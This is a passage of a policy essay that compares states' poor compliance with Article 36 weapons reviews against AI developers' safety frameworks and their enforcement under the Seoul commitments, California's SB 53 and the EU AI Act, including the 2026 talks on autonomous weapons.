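Cost explains less than it seems to, though. Article 36 allows a single official to conduct a review, and Buchan points out that Article 82 already requires parties to make legal advisers available to their commanders. A ministry with one competent military lawyer could therefore review a rifle or a mortar fairly cheaply. A lack of expertise is a better excuse for not reviewing an autonomous weapon than for never having reviewed any weapon.

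Giacca said that many states rely on information from manufacturers and reviews by other governments. This gives them some protection if the seller's government examined the weapon carefully, and an importer may reasonably doubt that its own review would find a fault that Swedish or American reviewers had missed. But Article 36 requires the importer to reach its own view. If the seller's government did not review the weapon either, the importer can rely only on what the manufacturer says.

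Exporters can have a commercial reason to avoid reviews. At the Sanremo round table, Bakhtiyar Tuzmukhamedov, vice-president of the Russian Association of International Law, said that some states argue reviews might compromise their arms exports. For example, a finding that a missile is lawful only in open country could make it harder to sell. He thought reviews were still in these states' interest because they build confidence.

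The lack of any consequence for skipping a review seems the most important of these explanations. The others are reasons why a review is inconvenient, but governments do many inconvenient things when someone checks whether they have done them.

### What the reviewing states have in common

Eleven countries are known to have review procedures of the kind described so far: Australia, Belgium, Germany, Israel, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, Sweden, Switzerland, the United Kingdom and the United States. All are wealthy and hold competitive elections, and most make weapons. Making weapons probably makes reviews easier, because a government that pays for a missile's development has its own engineers and test results, while one that buys the finished missile may have little more than the sales documents.

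However, an arms industry is neither necessary nor sufficient for a state to hold reviews. New Zealand makes few weapons but conducts reviews. In 2019 The Strategist found that it and Australia were the only Asia-Pacific countries on record as doing so. China, Japan and South Korea were not, although all three have joined the Protocol and have large arms industries and many lawyers.

The pattern may partly reflect how observers learn about reviews. Their sources are published guides, questionnaires and conferences, and open governments are more likely to contribute to these. China could review every weapon it builds without appearing in any count.

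### Whether the duty binds states outside the Protocol

About 20 states have not joined the Protocol, including India, Pakistan, Turkey, Israel and the United States. The rule in Article 36 could bind them only if it were also customary law. For a customary rule to exist, states must generally follow a practice because they believe the law requires it.

Wide membership of a treaty makes it hard to prove that custom also requires reviews, a difficulty lawyers call the Baxter paradox. When Belgium reviews a weapon, it may be keeping its treaty promise, which is no evidence of a rule outside the treaty. If nearly every state has joined, few remain outside whose behaviour could provide that evidence. International courts have sometimes avoided the problem by treating very wide and representative membership as evidence of custom in itself. The argument for custom is stronger if several treaties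 in succession contain the same rule. Buchan thinks the St Petersburg Declaration and the Protocol both contain the review rule, though Jevglevskaja disagrees.

Buchan sees two problems with this approach. First, more than 170 states have accepted the duty, but most probably do not carry it out, so treaty membership is poor evidence of what states do. Second, the practice of states outside the treaty deserves particular weight. Of those states, only the United States and Israel are known to conduct reviews, and neither has accepted that customary law requires them.

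Jevglevskaja (2021), in *Weapons Review Obligation under Customary International Law*, concludes that customary law does not require states to review new weapons. For such a rule to exist, state practice would have to be extensive and virtually uniform, with states reviewing weapons from the earliest stage because they believed they had to. She also rejects other experts' proposed compromise, a customary duty to review weapons only before fielding them, because she finds too little state practice to support even that.

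Buchan nevertheless thinks that Article 1 common to the Geneva Conventions obliges states outside the Protocol to review a weapon before fielding it, and the ICRC has also linked reviews to that article. The two scholars disagree partly because Jevglevskaja looks for a pattern of behaviour and does not find one, while Buchan asks what an existing duty requires in practice. His argument, which does not depend on how many states conduct reviews, is that a government can hardly ensure that its soldiers obey the law if it gives them weapons that nobody has checked.

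The argument that states outside the Protocol also have a duty to hold reviews has a weakness, which is that hardly any of them have acted as if they did. The less states refer to a duty, the harder it is to persuade them that they accepted it long ago, even though breaking a rule does not abolish it.

The United States and Israel already review new weapons, so a binding rule would mainly make it harder for them to stop doing so. A defence secretary can cancel a policy without asking any other country. The rule would require something new of states outside the Protocol that are not known to review weapons.

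### The talks on autonomous weapons

Diplomats have tried to persuade more states to review new weapons through talks on autonomous weapons. The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 parties that regulates particular weapons through separate protocols, including the 1995 ban on blinding lasers. Its parties include some important states that are not party to Additional Protocol I, such as the United States, Israel, India and Turkey.

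*Towards Multilateral Policy on Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Blanchard and Goussac, 2025) traces the subject back to United Nations reports on unlawful killings. One report, in 2013, recommended that states be transparent about their legal reviews of robotic weapons. Formal talks began the following year, and a group of government experts later took them over. In 2019 the group adopted 11 guiding principles, one of which restates the duty in Article 36. The principles did not settle whether states should negotiate a treaty.

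The experts then drafted a more detailed text. The December 2025 version, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), provides that states "should" conduct legal reviews when they study, develop, acquire or adopt an autonomous weapon. They should also review any modification that significantly affects how the weapon identifies, selects and engages targets, or its expected effects. This test is clearer than "material change" because engineers can see which functions to watch. The draft encourages states to exchange practices voluntarily, subject to national security and commercial confidentiality, but includes no request to report that a review took place.

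The word "should" was deliberate, since the draft uses "must" elsewhere, for example when it says states must have effective ways to investigate incidents that may have broken the law of war. The draft is therefore firmer about investigating possible violations involving autonomous weapons than about the reviews that might prevent them. Because its recommendations add to states' existing legal obligations, parties to the Protocol would still have a duty to conduct reviews, while other states would have only a recommendation to do so.

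Acheson (2026) reports in *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns* that some participants at an online consultation in January asked for legal reviews to be an obligation. Other delegations opposed this. When the group adopted its final report in September 2026, Turkey joined the consensus on the understanding that the agreed elements created no new legal obligations.

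Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) blames Russia, the United States and others for weakening the report at the end. The final version dropped references to design and development, and to predictability, reliability and explainability. It also narrowed the scope from all international law to humanitarian law. Article 36 applies from the study stage and covers any rule that binds the state, so a state that followed only the new text could start its review later and check less than Article 36 requires.

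### The November 2026 conference

By September, 76 states supported negotiating binding rules, including 70 parties to the convention (55 per cent of its members). At a preparatory meeting recorded in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*, Russia said it saw no convincing reason for new restrictions and that each state should decide how humans control its weapons. Austria wanted to negotiate a treaty and warned against having many national interpretations of the law.

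The convention's review conference opened in Geneva on 16 November. Its decisions require consensus, so a single state can block them. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) gives a treaty supporter's account of the last night. At about two in the morning, the experts were still to "negotiate" an instrument with prohibitions and restrictions under the text. Russia reportedly objected to both parts. By half past three, "negotiate" had been changed to "elaborate", and the prohibitions and restrictions had been removed.

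Under the final document, which the United Nations will issue as CCW/CONF.VII/11, the experts are to meet for ten days a year and report in 2028. According to 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026), a Japanese news report, they are to write an instrument that explains how humanitarian law applies to autonomous weapons and how states should implement it. They will also recommend whether the instrument should be binding. This is a small advance on their previous task, which was to draft only the elements of an instrument. A passage on legal reviews would fit the new task well but is not guaranteed.

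The United States had argued for a non-binding text because, it said, states could apply it at once, without waiting for ratification, and revise it as technology changed. The history of Article 36 gives this argument some support, because it shows that making a duty binding does not ensure that states carry it out. The article has been binding for almost fifty years, and about nine in ten parties are not known to comply. But this history gives no reason to think that a voluntary text would do better, and critics would have less to hold a government to. A treaty that required states to report their reviews would address the problem more directly than either side's proposal.

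Few states vote against new rules when a decision needs only a majority. On 29 October a UN General Assembly committee voted 163 to 5, with 9 abstentions, to call for negotiations. Belarus, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States voted against. The 163 states in favour are more than eight times the number known to review their weapons under the existing rule.

Some of the more practical work is done outside these talks. In late 2018 the ICRC brought representatives of 13 countries to Australia for a three-day seminar on Article 36. It also offers training to states that have no review procedure. This work can be slow too. The ICRC was already updating its 2006 guide to reviews in 2016, and the new version was still forthcoming in 2019.

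### Which AI developers have a policy

AI developers with a review policy are easier to count than states that hold weapons reviews, because the policies are public. Twenty companies made the Seoul commitments, and METR's December 2025 comparison covered policies from twelve: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. That is 60 per cent, roughly six times the share for weapons reviews. The figure has probably risen since, because California now requires large developers to publish a framework.

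The comparison is slightly too favorable to the companies. They chose to make the promise, whereas the parties to the Protocol include many small states that rarely buy a new weapon. The twenty signatories also exclude developers that never signed, such as China's DeepSeek. The eight signatories missing from METR's comparison include Mistral in France and Zhipu in China.

No public body tracks which developers follow the policies they have adopted. Outsiders learn about compliance from individual cases, such as the missing safety information for Gemini 2.5 Pro or METR's doubts about whether Anthropic's models had crossed a threshold. No developer has a record complete enough to show that it has always followed its framework. Similarly, observers can name the states that have a procedure for reviewing weapons but cannot tell how often those states use it.

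Still, a missed AI review is easier to notice. When a company releases a model, millions of people can see that it exists and look for its system card, whereas an army can store an unreviewed weapon for years before anyone outside hears of it. This advantage doesn't apply to models that a company uses only internally.

### Who can punish a developer

The legal duties on AI developers vary much more than those on states. The table sets the main ones beside Article 36.

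| Rule | Who is covered | Who checks from outside | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 36 | States that joined the Protocol | Nobody | None |
| Seoul commitments | Companies that signed | Nobody officially | None |
| US federal testing | Companies that submit a model | CAISI | None |
| California's Senate Bill 53 | Large frontier developers | California's attorney general | Up to $1 million per violation |
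| EU AI Act | Providers of general-purpose models on the EU market | European Commission | Up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

American federal testing of AI is the most similar to the system of weapons reviews, since a company that refuses it breaks no law. Sexton considers most laboratories cooperative but warns that they can withdraw at any time, as Anthropic did in Britain with Mythos 5.1. Sexton wants Congress to make vetting compulsory and to raise CAISI's budget from $15 million to at least $100 million a year.

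The FRONTIER Act, a bill, would require a licensed private auditor that found an imminent catastrophic risk to tell the commerce secretary within 72 hours. The secretary could then suspend or restrict the model, even during development. For now, the government's strongest tool is an export control order like the one it used against Fable 5. It did not issue that order as a penalty for skipping a test.

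The European Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. For a company with a turnover above €500 million, the maximum fine is 3% of turnover. A developer with a turnover of €10 billion could therefore be fined up to €300 million, which is large enough for its board to notice. California's maximum of $1 million per violation would matter less to the same company, although several violations would add up and a public lawsuit would damage its reputation.

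No outside body can fine a defence ministry for failing to review a missile. If the lack of consequences is the main reason so few states comply with Article 36, compliance with the European rules should be better. It is too early to tell, because the Commission has had the power to impose fines for only four months.

### Developers that escape the rules

A few large companies build most frontier models, so a regulator has far fewer organisations to watch than the 174 parties to the Protocol, but several kinds of developer are still hard to reach.

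California's main duties apply only to developers that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. A well-funded laboratory with a powerful model but few customers can fall below the revenue limit. It would still have to publish some information when it released the model, but it would not need a full framework.

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, someone else could make the model considerably more dangerous without triggering a provider's duty to review it. The AI Act exempts many open models from some of its duties, but not those it classes as posing systemic risk, so the original developer of such a model has to assess it. But under the Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies another company's model generally becomes responsible as a provider only if it uses more than a third of the computing power that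 went into the original. Removing a model's refusals takes a tiny fraction of that.

Businesses that build products on an open model are in much the same position as a country that imports its weapons. They rely on a review by the original developer, who could not foresee every change or use, and most lack the staff to conduct their own.

European law applies to foreign developers that offer their models in the EU, but it can be harder to enforce against them. The Commission can threaten an American company with offices and customers in Europe, but it may struggle to collect a fine from a Chinese laboratory that has neither and just posts its weights online. It could restrict the model's distribution in Europe, but people who had already downloaded it would keep their copies. China's approval system covers public AI services, but its regulators do not answer to European ones.

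The AI Act also exempts AI systems used exclusively for military purposes. If a European army buys a system built only for choosing targets, the legal check before use is the army's own Article 36 review, and most parties to the Protocol are not known to conduct such reviews.
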